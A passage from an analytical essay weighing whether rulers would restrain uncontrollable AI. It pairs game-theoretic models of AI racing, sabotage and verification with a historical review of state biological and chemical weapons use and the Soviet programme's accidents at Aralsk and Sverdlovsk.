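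Sabotage could change two of the four payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above. Suppose that half the time it stops a state that races alone and leaves that state with a payoff of 1, because the state has wasted its investment and perhaps suffered other damage. Racing alone is then worth 2.5 on average instead of 4, so it is worth less than mutual restraint, which pays 3. Holding back alone also becomes less dangerous, since the state that holds back can still stop its rival.

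Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND object that a government that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If they are right, a lone racer whose programme is sabotaged ends up with 3, the same as if he had never raced. Racing alone is then worth 3.5 and is still the better choice.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and that Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the paper's author had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never halted them. A government could also approach full automation of AI research in such small steps that no single step seemed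 to justify an attack. MIRI would rather set limits much earlier, on advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, where violations are easier to see.

Governments may also misjudge what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a state might mistake a national cloud-computing scheme for a superintelligence project and attack it, or miss a real breakthrough because it was watching chips and data centres instead of algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, although they had followed China's AI industry for years. If each side thinks the other may attack on poor evidence, each has a reason to attack first.

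Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They think an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to respond. Even if sabotage only delayed a determined government, that government would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would reveal its intentions. They concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. So a regime with no prospect of winning the race could still gamble by attacking the leading country instead of deploying its own AI.

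### What would favour restraint

Verification lowers *q*, the probability that the rival is racing, but does not change the payoffs. In the trust dilemma, this can be enough to make a state hold back. A state that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to race will do so if inspectors convince it that the probability is only 20 per cent. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, verification has no effect, because a state does better by racing even if its rival is certain to hold back. If the game continues over many rounds, Abraham and colleagues show that the threat of racing in return can keep both sides from racing, but only if each can detect the other's cheating.

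Katzke and Futerman think it is feasible to verify an agreement limiting superintelligence, though not one limiting AI in general. A superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could supply further evidence. Verification would be less feasible if developers learned to spread the work over many small sites or to do it with far less computing power. Secretive governments have a poor record of keeping treaties that lack effective inspection. The Soviet Union, for example, breached the biological weapons treaty.

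Two modelling results together favour inspections that reveal whether a state is keeping its promise and as little as possible about how good its AI is. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams learn how capable their rivals are. The teams in their model have no way to reach an agreement, so the finding does not rule out inspections that check whether one is being kept. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide their progress for a time, restraint became harder, because a firm could build up a bigger lead before its rival responded. Governments would want inspections to reveal little about their AI anyway, since they fear that inspectors will learn military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a data centre and report only whether it complied.

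If evidence of danger convinces a government that loss of control is more likely, or would be worse, it expects a lower payoff from racing alone, and a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a trust dilemma. But both sides have to be convinced. Suppose China's leaders believe they are in a trust dilemma but know that the American government still sees a prisoner's dilemma. They can be sure that the Americans will race, so they will race too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. A warning that one government keeps secret may therefore do little good. One that both leaders acknowledge, for instance in talks like those between Trump and Xi in November 2026, could change what each expects of the other.

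States would also have less reason to race if losing were safer. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand an adversary's advanced AI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. In the trust dilemma above, a state holds back unless it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to race. Raising the payoff for holding back alone from 1 to 1.5 increases that threshold to 67 per cent.

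Enforcement makes racing less attractive by penalising it. Katzke and Futerman expect to need little of it, since in a trust dilemma no state wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will break any treaty not backed by the threat of force, as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. An embattled ruler is the hardest to deter. If sabotage returns him to the 30 per cent chance of survival he had without AI, he loses nothing by trying, however likely the sabotage is to succeed. If being caught would cut his chance to 10 per cent, he would hold back if he thought the project had more than about a 57 per cent chance of failing. To restrain him, other states would have to threaten his hold on power as well as his data centres, and MIRI warns that threats of broader punishment are more likely to escalate than threats to the project alone.

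## Has fear of self-harm kept governments from using biological weapons?

Several governments have built biological weapons, but few are known to have used them. If they held back for fear of infecting their own side, that would support the idea that rulers will avoid using AI they cannot control. But in most of the best-documented cases, other reasons explain the restraint better than this fear does.

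A biological weapon spreads a disease-causing organism or a toxin, which is a poison made by a living thing. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2004) lists the main drawbacks of these weapons as delayed effects, dependence on the weather, lasting contamination and the risk of infecting friendly forces. An army can reduce that last risk by vaccinating its soldiers, attacking far from its own lines, or choosing an agent that dies quickly or does not pass between people. Anthrax kills many of those who inhale it but hardly ever spreads from person to person, as smallpox and pneumonic plague do. A government that fears harming itself can therefore choose anthrax over smallpox instead of giving up biological weapons, much as the secure ruler in the earlier model limits a powerful AI system instead of renouncing it.

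### Why non-use is weak evidence

At least five reasons could explain why a government with a biological weapon is never seen to use it, and each implies something different about where it would hold back.

| Explanation | Where the government would hold back |
|---|---|
| Fear of blowback | Everywhere its own side might be infected, even against an enemy too weak to retaliate |
| Fear of retaliation | Against strong enemies, but not against rebels or weak neighbours |
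| Poor military value | Wherever another weapon would work better |
| Legal and moral norms | Even where use would be safe and effective |
| Secrecy | Nowhere, since it uses the weapon and hides the fact |

If two nuclear powers fight a war and neither uses biological weapons, all five explanations fit. Telling them apart requires comparing how the same government acts against strong and weak enemies, or how it uses contagious and non-contagious agents. Few governments have had enough of these weapons and fought enough wars to allow such comparisons.

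Secrecy makes it hard to know when biological weapons have been used. Koblentz notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s, and nobody noticed until its leaders went on trial years later. The cult had used harmless strains by mistake. Researchers still disagree about whether Rhodesia's white minority government caused an anthrax epidemic that infected more than 10,000 people in the country between 1978 and 1980.

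The military value of biological weapons also depends on a state's aims. Koblentz rejects the common view that they are useless in war. He thinks they suit a state planning a surprise attack on a stronger opponent's ports, airfields and supply bases, where the several days the weapons take to work matter less than on the front line. A government satisfied with its position has less use for them.

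### Japan and Germany

Japan is the clearest modern case of a state using contagious disease in war. Its main biological weapons group, Unit 731, worked in occupied Manchuria under the army doctor Ishii Shiro and killed many prisoners in experiments. Japanese aircraft dropped fleas carrying plague on the Chinese cities of Ningbo in 1940 and Changde in 1941. A Tokyo court confirmed in 2002 that the army had waged biological warfare in China.

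In 1942 Japanese forces invaded the provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangxi to destroy airfields that American bombers might use. Their biological warfare units contaminated wells, fields and food with cholera, typhoid and other diseases, and Japanese soldiers then moved through some of the contaminated areas. In *Factories of Death* (1994), the historian Sheldon Harris reports more than 10,000 Japanese casualties and about 1,700 deaths, mostly from cholera.

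The evidence for these numbers is thin. They come from a Japanese prisoner who told American interrogators that he had seen them at a headquarters in Nanjing. He believed the true toll was higher, because officers tended to play down bad news. But cholera and dysentery were common among armies in China, so some of the men may have caught them naturally. The Japanese army also destroyed many of its biological warfare records in 1945. It is well established that Japan spread disease during the campaign, and its own soldiers probably fell ill as a result, but the number is little better than a guess.

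Even if the prisoner was right, the outbreak did not endanger the government in Tokyo. Japan lost about two million soldiers in the war, and its leaders could lose 1,700 more without risking their positions. In the earlier model's terms, *v*, a ruler's chance of staying in power after losing control, was almost as high as *b*, his chance if he kept control. Such an outbreak gives a regime reason to vaccinate its troops or plan its attacks better, but hardly any reason to give up the weapons to protect its hold on power.

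Fear of runaway disease may have helped stop a Japanese plan to spread plague in California. Naval planners proposed launching aircraft from submarines to release infected fleas over the state, but General Umezu Yoshijiro, the army's chief of staff, vetoed the plan in March 1945. According to one of the planners, who described the decision publicly in 1977, Umezu said that germ warfare would become an endless battle between humanity and bacteria, and that the world would scorn Japan for it. Umezu also had reason to fear retaliation. Japan had used poison gas widely in China, which could not reply in kind, but largely avoided using it against American forces, whose president had publicly threatened to retaliate with gas.

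Hitler forbade offensive biological weapons work in 1942 but allowed defensive research. Kurt Blome, a senior Nazi doctor backed by Heinrich Himmler, still planned research on plague at an institute near Poznań. Historians have attributed the ban to Hitler's personal revulsion, fear of retaliation and doubts about whether anyone could control an epidemic, but he left no clear explanation.

Hitler's decision not to use nerve gas in battle suggests that fear of contagion was not his only reason for avoiding biological weapons. Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that its enemies did not have. Tabun can drift on the wind, but it does not multiply or pass from one victim to the next. In 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist who helped run the programme, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too, and in larger quantities. Ambros was wrong, but if Hitler believed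 him, he had good reason to fear retaliation. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, also considers fear of retaliation in kind an important reason why the main powers did not use chemical weapons against each other in the Second World War.

Hitler also did not use tabun in the spring of 1945, when he had almost no chance of survival and was ordering the destruction of Germany's own industry and bridges. This is weak evidence that a ruler with nothing left to lose will show restraint, because by then his air force was too weak to deliver much gas, the Red Army had overrun the main tabun factory, and some of his officials were resisting his orders. Gas would probably not have saved him either, so he had little reason to gamble on it, however desperate he was.

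### The United States and Iraq

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in November 1969. His public argument was about self-harm. He said the weapons' consequences were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and warned of global epidemics. But the army had already avoided most of that danger, because the main lethal agents in the American arsenal, anthrax and tularaemia, seldom or never pass between people.

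Koblentz argues that at least part of officials' worry was that an American programme might encourage weaker countries to build their own biological weapons, which were cheap and destructive. The United States already had nuclear weapons for killing on that scale and for deterring an attack, so it would lose little by giving up biological ones. Poor Toulabi adds that public opposition was growing at home and abroad and that governments were discussing a treaty to ban the weapons. A nerve gas accident that killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968 had increased the opposition.

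Nixon faced pressure from voters and Congress that a dictator would not. But an autocrat might share most of his reasons for giving up biological weapons, such as already having better weapons and not wanting to arm weaker rivals. Poor Toulabi finds no clear difference between democracies and other states in their demand for chemical and biological weapons.

Scientists at the Central Intelligence Agency kept a small stock of toxins that they should have destroyed under the president's decision, and a congressional investigation discovered it only in 1975. Koblentz blames extreme secrecy, which left the agency's stocks outside the checks that other officials applied to the army's.

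Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had a more immediate reason to think about his own survival. After he invaded Kuwait in August 1990, an American-led coalition prepared to drive his army out, and his scientists rushed to fill bombs and missile warheads with anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin, a poison from mould that can cause liver cancer. None of these passes between people, so Iraq could have used them on distant targets with little fear of an epidemic spreading back to Iraq.

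Koblentz writes that Saddam gave some of his missile commanders advance orders to launch chemical and biological warheads if a nuclear weapon struck Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership there. Losing contact is a much looser condition than the regime being about to fall, the condition given in some accounts. Coalition aircraft were bombing Iraq's communications, so a commander whose radio link failed could have wrongly concluded that the government had fallen.

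The orders could not have deterred an attack on Baghdad, because neither the United States nor Israel knew of them until Iraqi officials disclosed them in 1995. They make more sense as preparation for revenge than as a deterrent. Once the regime was gone, the wish to stay in power would have given Saddam no reason to spare Riyadh or Tel Aviv. He was also willing to risk a mistaken launch, which could have brought about his own destruction.

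The commanders never fired these missiles. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, and no nuclear weapon struck the city. Saddam himself chose not to order a biological attack, probably because he feared the response. About a week before the war, the American secretary of state, James Baker, had warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that the United States would aim to eliminate the regime if Iraq used such weapons. Aziz later told United Nations inspectors that Iraq had understood this as a nuclear threat. The warheads' poor military value may also have contributed to Saddam's decision, since they were crude and would probably have destroyed much of their contents on impact.

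Events a few weeks later help distinguish between the explanations. In March 1991, after the ceasefire, Shia rebels seized cities in southern Iraq, and the regime came closer to falling than it had during the war. American investigators who questioned Iraqi officials after 2003 concluded that helicopters had dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on rebels around Karbala. Saddam had not used sarin against the coalition. Neither the gas nor international law had changed in those weeks, but the rebels had no protective equipment, could not retaliate and had a real chance of overthrowing him.

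### Weapons against one's own people

Koblentz later built a theory of "regime security" around cases like this, which he published in 2013 (abstract in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents*). Most earlier work explained chemical and biological weapons as a response to foreign threats. Koblentz argues that an authoritarian regime may also acquire and use them because it fears coups, insurgencies or domestic rivals. His main cases are South Africa and Iraq, and he also points to Syria.

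Poor Toulabi gives several reasons these weapons might appeal to such a regime. Rebels can seldom retaliate in kind. Gas can kill or terrify people in mountains and crowded cities, where the government would otherwise need many soldiers, and a covert poisoning may avoid foreign condemnation. A ruler who worries about his army's loyalty has particular reason to want a weapon that needs few soldiers.

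South Africa's white minority government started a secret programme called Project Coast in 1981. It developed poisons, including anthrax, for assassination and sabotage, mostly against black nationalist opponents. A former officer testified that agents had tried to put cholera into the water supply of a refugee camp in Namibia in 1989 but failed because the water was chlorinated. Cholera is contagious, and South African officials and soldiers lived in the territory. They may have thought clean water and good medical care would protect them.

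The government ended the programme in 1993, as it negotiated the transfer of power to the black majority. Poor Toulabi writes that it did so partly to stop a future government led by the African National Congress from obtaining the weapons. Foreign pressure and stronger civilian control also mattered. The outgoing rulers' fear of who would control the weapons next did more to end the programme than any danger from the germs.

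On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin struck rebel-held suburbs of Damascus, only a few kilometres from the centre of Syria's capital. The American government estimated that the attack killed 1,429 people and blamed President Bashar al-Assad's forces. Sarin is deadly but evaporates quickly, so a commander who chose his target and the weather carefully could use it close to home. Assad agreed to give up his chemical weapons only when the United States threatened to bomb him. International investigators later found that his forces had used sarin again in 2017.

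These cases show that the wish to stay in power can be a motive for using a terrible weapon, but not that it is the usual motive for building one. Poor Toulabi looked for combinations of conditions that preceded decisions to start or end weapons programmes between 1946 and 2010. Of the 14 decisions to seek chemical weapons that he analysed, eight involved a rival that had them, and four fitted an explanation based on severe domestic unrest. Of the seven decisions to seek biological weapons, five fitted an explanation based on a rival that had them, and only South Africa's and Rhodesia's fitted one based on domestic unrest.

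With so few cases, one wrongly dated programme could change the results. But the results suggest that Iraq's use of its weapons supports Koblentz's theory better than its acquisition of them does. Iraq and Syria both began their programmes with foreign enemies in mind, as Poor Toulabi points out, and later used the weapons against their own people. A regime that builds a dangerous technology against a rival may find new uses for it when the regime's position weakens.

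### Coup-proofing and the search for substitutes

Fear of a coup can also lead rulers to such weapons indirectly. In *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016) argue that rulers who divide their forces, restrict communication between them and promote officers for loyalty end up with armies that fight badly. When these rulers face a foreign threat, they look for substitutes, such as allies or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The main example is Iraq in the 1980s, where Saddam feared that a larger army might overthrow him, so he used chemical weapons to strengthen the one he had against Iran. Military AI could appeal to such a ruler for similar reasons, because it could strengthen his army without adding soldiers who might join a coup.

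Brown and colleagues tested the argument on countries around the world between 1970 and 2001. One of their measures of coup-proofing was the effective number of ground forces, which counts rival organisations according to their size. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each force's share of the troops. Two equal forces give 1/(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2, while an army with 90 per cent of the troops and a guard with 10 per cent give about 1.2. They also looked at regimes in which an ethnic minority held power, because such regimes often reserve important military posts for their own group. After allowing for other influences, such as foreign rivalries, they found support for the predicted link between coup-proofing and the pursuit of these weapons.

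One estimate gave a minority regime a 98.4 per cent chance of possessing nuclear weapons and a comparable regime without minority rule a 42.6 per cent chance. Both figures are predictions for a state in particular circumstances and are not typical of dictatorships, most of which have never had nuclear weapons. Few minority regimes have built a nuclear weapon (apartheid South Africa is the obvious example), so an estimate this large may depend on one or two countries. The analysis also cannot prove that coup-proofing was why these regimes had nuclear weapons. A regime with many enemies at home and abroad might divide its army and seek such weapons for separate reasons.

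The data on chemical and biological programmes are a bigger problem. Brown and colleagues took them from a dataset by Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang, which lists 33 states as having sought chemical weapons and 16 as having sought biological weapons between 1945 and 2000. Poor Toulabi examined the underlying sources and considers these totals far too high. For example, the dataset includes Afghanistan, although one of the two sources cited for that entry concluded that the Afghan government was very unlikely to have had a chemical weapons capability.

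Errors in the data could have created some of the link that Brown and colleagues found. They expected these errors mainly to hide a real link, as random errors would. But many of the entries come from American government allegations, which Poor Toulabi argues tend to exaggerate the threat, particularly from poorer countries outside the West. Many of those countries were also dictatorships with divided armies.

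McMahon, a co-author of the study, has questioned a step in its argument. In *Protecting the State* (2015), he contends that choosing officers for their ties to the regime need not weaken an army, because a ruler can trust loyal officers with more power, and he cites Iraq's forces in the war with Iran as evidence. If he is right, rulers who rely on loyal officers have less need of substitutes for a strong army. But having a capable and loyal force did not make Saddam give up nerve gas. Iraq still used it when its elite Republican Guard recaptured the al-Faw peninsula in 1988.

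### Do regimes prefer weapons they can aim?

The governments of Iraq and Syria both killed large numbers of people with gas, but neither is known to have carried out a large biological attack. This might suggest that dictators use weapons they can aim, such as nerve gas, and avoid those that spread. The American choice of anthrax and tularaemia over smallpox fits the same pattern.

But gas is faster than a contagious disease as well as easier to aim. It works within minutes or hours, while most diseases take days, so a general facing an Iranian assault would have preferred gas even if there had been no danger of infecting his own men. The biological agents that Iraq put into its warheads also do not spread from person to person, so fear of an epidemic cannot explain why Iraq did not use them.

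Armies cannot perfectly control nerve and mustard gas either. In 1983 Iraq reportedly used mustard gas against Iranian troops on high ground, and the gas, which is heavier than air, flowed downhill onto the Iraqis. Iraq kept using chemical weapons for another five years and became better at it.

Other cases contradict the inference. Hitler refrained from using tabun, although it does not spread from person to person. Japan repeatedly spread plague and cholera among Chinese people who could not retaliate, even though its own army was stationed in China. The Soviet Union prepared smallpox and plague for use as weapons. Fear of self-harm seems to influence which agents some governments choose and how they use them, but the record contains no clear case of an authoritarian regime giving up a weapon it wanted mainly because of this fear.

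This is some evidence that a dictator would put limits on a dangerous AI system, and weaker evidence that he would refuse to deploy it. Limits may also be harder to choose for AI. Military planners knew before they built a weapon that smallpox spreads between people and anthrax rarely does, because doctors had observed both diseases for centuries. A ruler has no comparable record for a new AI system.

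## Why did the Soviet Union build contagious weapons, and what did its accidents change?

The Soviet Union made weapons out of smallpox and plague, which could have spread back to its own population. There is no good evidence that it ever used them in war. But its biological weapons work killed some of its own citizens in peacetime, and the programme continued for more than a decade after the worst known accident. The Soviet case is therefore evidence about whether a dictatorship will build and handle something that could escape, rather than whether it will use it.

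### A treaty and a bigger programme

The Soviet army began developing biological weapons in about 1928. The government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making or keeping such weapons, in April 1972 and ratified it in 1975, while expanding its own programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the expansion to a decision Soviet leaders made between 1969 and 1971, as the United States was giving up its own biological weapons.

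Much of the growth was in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like a civilian drug business but worked for the Ministry of Defence. One of its main tasks was to use genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make germs deadlier, hardier or resistant to medicines. The ministry also kept its own older facilities, including institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk and a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height and the military facilities another 15,000. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, put the total at about 60,000.

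According to Zilinskas, two men were mainly responsible for the expansion. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the army's programme, had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wanted money for modern biology, in which the Soviet Union had fallen far behind. He supposedly remarked that the Party's leaders would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Several former weapons scientists said that biological warfare did not interest him. If they were right, a programme that endangered the population grew partly because he wanted money for research.

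Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. Journalists watched the Americans destroy their stocks, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former weapons laboratories, but its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the American work was continuing in secret. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the programme, conclude that this false belief at least led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

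The Convention did not provide for inspections, which might have corrected the mistake. In the trust dilemma described earlier, each side holds back if it believes the other will. Here the United States did hold back, but the Soviet Union did not believe it. Some Soviet officials may have preferred not to believe it. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services probably knew the truth, and he notes that military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to get funding for new weapons.

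### How planners expected to protect their own side

Davis sorts the main agents by their intended targets.

| Target | Main agents | Do they spread between people? |
|---|---|---|
| Troops on the battlefield | Tularaemia, Venezuelan equine encephalitis | Rarely or never |
| Areas behind the front, such as ports and supply depots | Anthrax, Marburg virus | Anthrax hardly ever; Marburg through contact with body fluids |
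| Enemy cities | Smallpox, plague | Yes, including through the air |

Planners probably kept the most contagious weapons for the targets farthest from their own troops. Zilinskas reasons that smallpox and plague would have suited an attack on American cities after a nuclear war, to kill the survivors, because an ocean would separate the epidemic from the Soviet Union. But when he and Leitenberg asked former weapons scientists how the army meant to use its biological weapons, many named China as the target because its population was so much larger. China had a long land border with the Soviet Union, so Zilinskas thinks an agent such as Marburg virus would have made more sense there than smallpox, which might have spread through neighbouring countries where fewer people were vaccinated. All of this is informed guesswork, since none of the scientists had clearance to see the war plans.

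Vaccination was the other main protection. Almost the whole Soviet population had been vaccinated against smallpox when the programme expanded. The country's "anti-plague system", a public health agency for dangerous diseases, led a programme of defence against biological attack called Project 5 (Zilinskas, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, 2006). Much of the Soviet research on Ebola seems to have been aimed at a vaccine for the army, according to *Ebola crisis rekindles concerns about secret research in Russian military labs* (Bangor Daily News, 2014).

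These protections had obvious gaps. Travellers carry diseases across oceans. Plague that resisted common antibiotics would resist them in Soviet hospitals too, and a smallpox strain with added genes might have been harder to vaccinate against. Countries also stopped routine smallpox vaccination after the disease was eradicated, so the number of unprotected children grew in both the Soviet Union and the United States. The archives that might show whether Soviet leaders considered these dangers are still closed.

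### Smallpox at Aralsk, 1971

In the summer of 1971 the research ship *Lev Berg* sailed around the Aral Sea to study the damage from irrigation projects. On 6 August a 24-year-old fisheries scientist on board developed a fever that turned out to be smallpox. She went home to Aralsk, a port of about 50,000 people, where her nine-year-old brother caught it. The country had not had a case for ten years, and doctors took about six weeks to recognise the disease. Ten people fell ill, and three of them died, a young woman and two babies who had not been vaccinated.

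Once they had the diagnosis, the authorities vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in less than two weeks, put hundreds into isolation and stopped almost all transport in and out of the city. An international agreement required them to tell the World Health Organization, but they did not, and the outbreak stayed secret for three decades. Tucker and Zilinskas published the Soviet medical report in 2002.

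The report suggests that the scientist caught smallpox ashore at a port the ship visited, or that the virus came from Afghanistan, where the disease still existed. Tucker and Zilinskas think a weapons test on Vozrozhdeniye Island is more likely. The army had developed smallpox as a weapon and tested such weapons on the island, and nobody reported cases in the Soviet republics between Afghanistan and Aralsk.

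According to RFE/RL, Petr Burgasov, a general and former senior figure in the programme, later said that a smallpox test had caused the deaths. He said a research boat had come within 15 kilometres of the island, closer than the rules allowed. In *Smallpox Aralsk incident*, Rigdon and Fricker call the evidence circumstantial. That is fair, but Burgasov had no obvious reason to invent an accident that embarrassed his own side.

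If the test was the cause, the military was responsible for the accident, since Biopreparat did not yet exist. The island was supposed to be safe because it was isolated. During the testing season the wind usually blew south, where the nearest shore was about 125 kilometres away, but that distance did little to protect passing ships.

Vaccination may not have worked as well as expected either. Seven of the ten patients had been vaccinated, and Alan Zelicoff, a doctor who analysed the outbreak for Tucker and Zilinskas, suspected that the strain could partly overcome the vaccine. Ten cases are too few to prove this, and all seven survived, so the vaccine may well have saved them. If Zelicoff was right, though, the army had released a strain that could partly overcome its own country's main defence. The army kept testing biological weapons on the island for about two more decades.

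### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

The Soviet army made dried anthrax spores at Compound 19, a base in the city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), which had more than a million people. In April and May 1979, dozens of people in the city died of anthrax. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites Soviet reports of 96 cases and 66 deaths, while *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed cases of inhaled anthrax and 68 deaths.

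The best-known account of the cause comes from Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief before he moved to the United States in 1992. Alibek and Handelman (1999) write in *Biohazard* that a technician removed a clogged air filter at the end of a shift and left a note for his supervisor. The supervisor did not copy it into the logbook, so the next shift started the drying machines without a filter. Spores blew out of the exhaust pipes for several hours before anyone noticed.

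The government blamed contaminated meat, which can cause anthrax. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, and his colleagues tested this explanation in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They interviewed survivors and the families of the dead to find out where each patient had been during the day in early April, and plotted the places on a map. Most lay in a narrow strip running from the military base to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in several villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in this direction on 2 April, shortly before the first patients fell ill. Spores drifting on the wind would produce such a strip, whereas contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they had bought or eaten it.

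The map also casts doubt on Alibek's date for the leak. The patients' daytime locations line up with the wind, which fits a release on Monday better than one on the night of Friday 30 March, when he says it happened. He suggests that the KGB later changed the dates in medical records. Alibek was working in Siberia at the time and heard about the accident from others. The missing filter is a plausible cause, but the evidence for where the spores came from is much stronger than the evidence for how they got out.

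Alibek and Handelman describe a cover-up in which officials handed out leaflets warning people not to buy meat from unofficial sellers, killed more than a hundred stray dogs and jailed several traders. KGB officers posing as doctors visited bereaved families with false death certificates. City workers hosed down roofs and roads, which Alibek believes threw spores back into the air and caused more cases. The narrow strip on the map suggests that the hosing caused few extra cases, and later cases could have come from the original release because inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness. Secrecy probably did more harm by delaying diagnosis, since antibiotics work well against inhaled anthrax only if doctors give them early. Guillemin (2002) examines this delay in *The Political Determinants of Delayed Diagnosis*.

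News of the outbreak reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt, according to the National Security Archive. American analysts reviewed satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring and found signs of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov. In June 1980 the Soviet news agency TASS insisted that the outbreak was natural.

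Some Western experts also doubted the American accusation. Alibek and Handelman quote Zilinskas, later the programme's historian, as writing in 1980 that no nation "would be so stupid" as to put a biological weapons plant near a large city. He wrongly inferred what the Soviet government had done from what a sensible government would fear. People who argue that dictators will avoid uncontrollable AI reason in much the same way.

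### A larger factory in a more remote place

The accident did change where the Soviet Union made anthrax. Alibek and Handelman write that in 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, ordered the army's equipment moved from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, a Biopreparat site in the deserts of northern Kazakhstan. Alibek soon became the site's director. Western governments were watching Sverdlovsk, and Biopreparat's civilian appearance made the work easier to hide. The move also settled a rivalry between the army, which the accident had embarrassed, and Biopreparat, which was eager to take over.

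Production capacity then grew, and by 1987 Stepnogorsk could make two tonnes of anthrax a day and the country as a whole 5,000 tonnes a year, according to *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union*. Both figures depend on Alibek's account, and they seem to describe what the factories could have produced in a war, not what they normally made.

The move probably made another disaster on the scale of Sverdlovsk less likely. Far fewer people lived near Stepnogorsk, and Alibek says he applied the lessons of the accident at the plants he ran. But more anthrax could now escape. The Sverdlovsk leak may have involved as little as a few milligrams of spores, and two tonnes is hundreds of millions of times as much. The false story about meat also misled doctors elsewhere in the country, who might have had to recognise the next leak.

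Soviet leaders had reacted similarly to an earlier accident. In 1937 Abram Berlin, a scientist at an army institute outside Moscow, unknowingly infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine. He travelled to the capital and infected two other people, and all three died. According to Zilinskas, the Kremlin decided that the institute endangered Moscow and moved it to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away. This is the clearest known case of Soviet leaders acting out of fear of their own germs, but they did not stop the work.

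Accidents could even lead to better weapons. In 1953 anthrax leaked from the army's institute in Kirov into the sewers. Alibek and Handelman write that three years later a scientist found a more virulent strain in a rodent from the same sewers, and that the army used it to make the anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk.

### Biopreparat's accidents, and a disputed epidemic

Biopreparat's best-known accident happened in April 1988 at Vector, its virus research centre in Siberia. Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist there, pricked himself with a syringe of Marburg virus and died on 30 April. According to Harmon (2002), in *Germs*, his colleagues found that the virus had changed in his body, turned the new strain into a weapon and named it "Variant U" after him. Another person at Vector later caught the same strain but survived.

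Alibek caught tularaemia after a laboratory accident at Biopreparat's plant in Omutninsk. He told a visiting general that he had a cold, and treated himself with antibiotics that a friend's wife had brought him. He is a better witness to this accident than to Sverdlovsk, because it happened to him and the story reflects poorly on him. His concealment also suggests that the leadership may never have heard about many small accidents.

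The influenza epidemic of 1977 is a more doubtful case. The Soviet Union reported it first, so it became known as Russian flu, but scientists in China had isolated the virus several months earlier. The virus was of a type that had disappeared in 1957, and its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950, which suggests that someone had kept it frozen. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin in Research Facility Escapes* considers a laboratory accident or a trial of a live vaccine the most likely source. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* recounts that experts meeting at the World Health Organization in 1976 had warned against live vaccines made from a related virus, which makes a vaccine trial plausible. But *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*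 cautions that nobody has confirmed either explanation, and there is no good evidence that the virus came from a weapons programme.

### How reliable are the sources?

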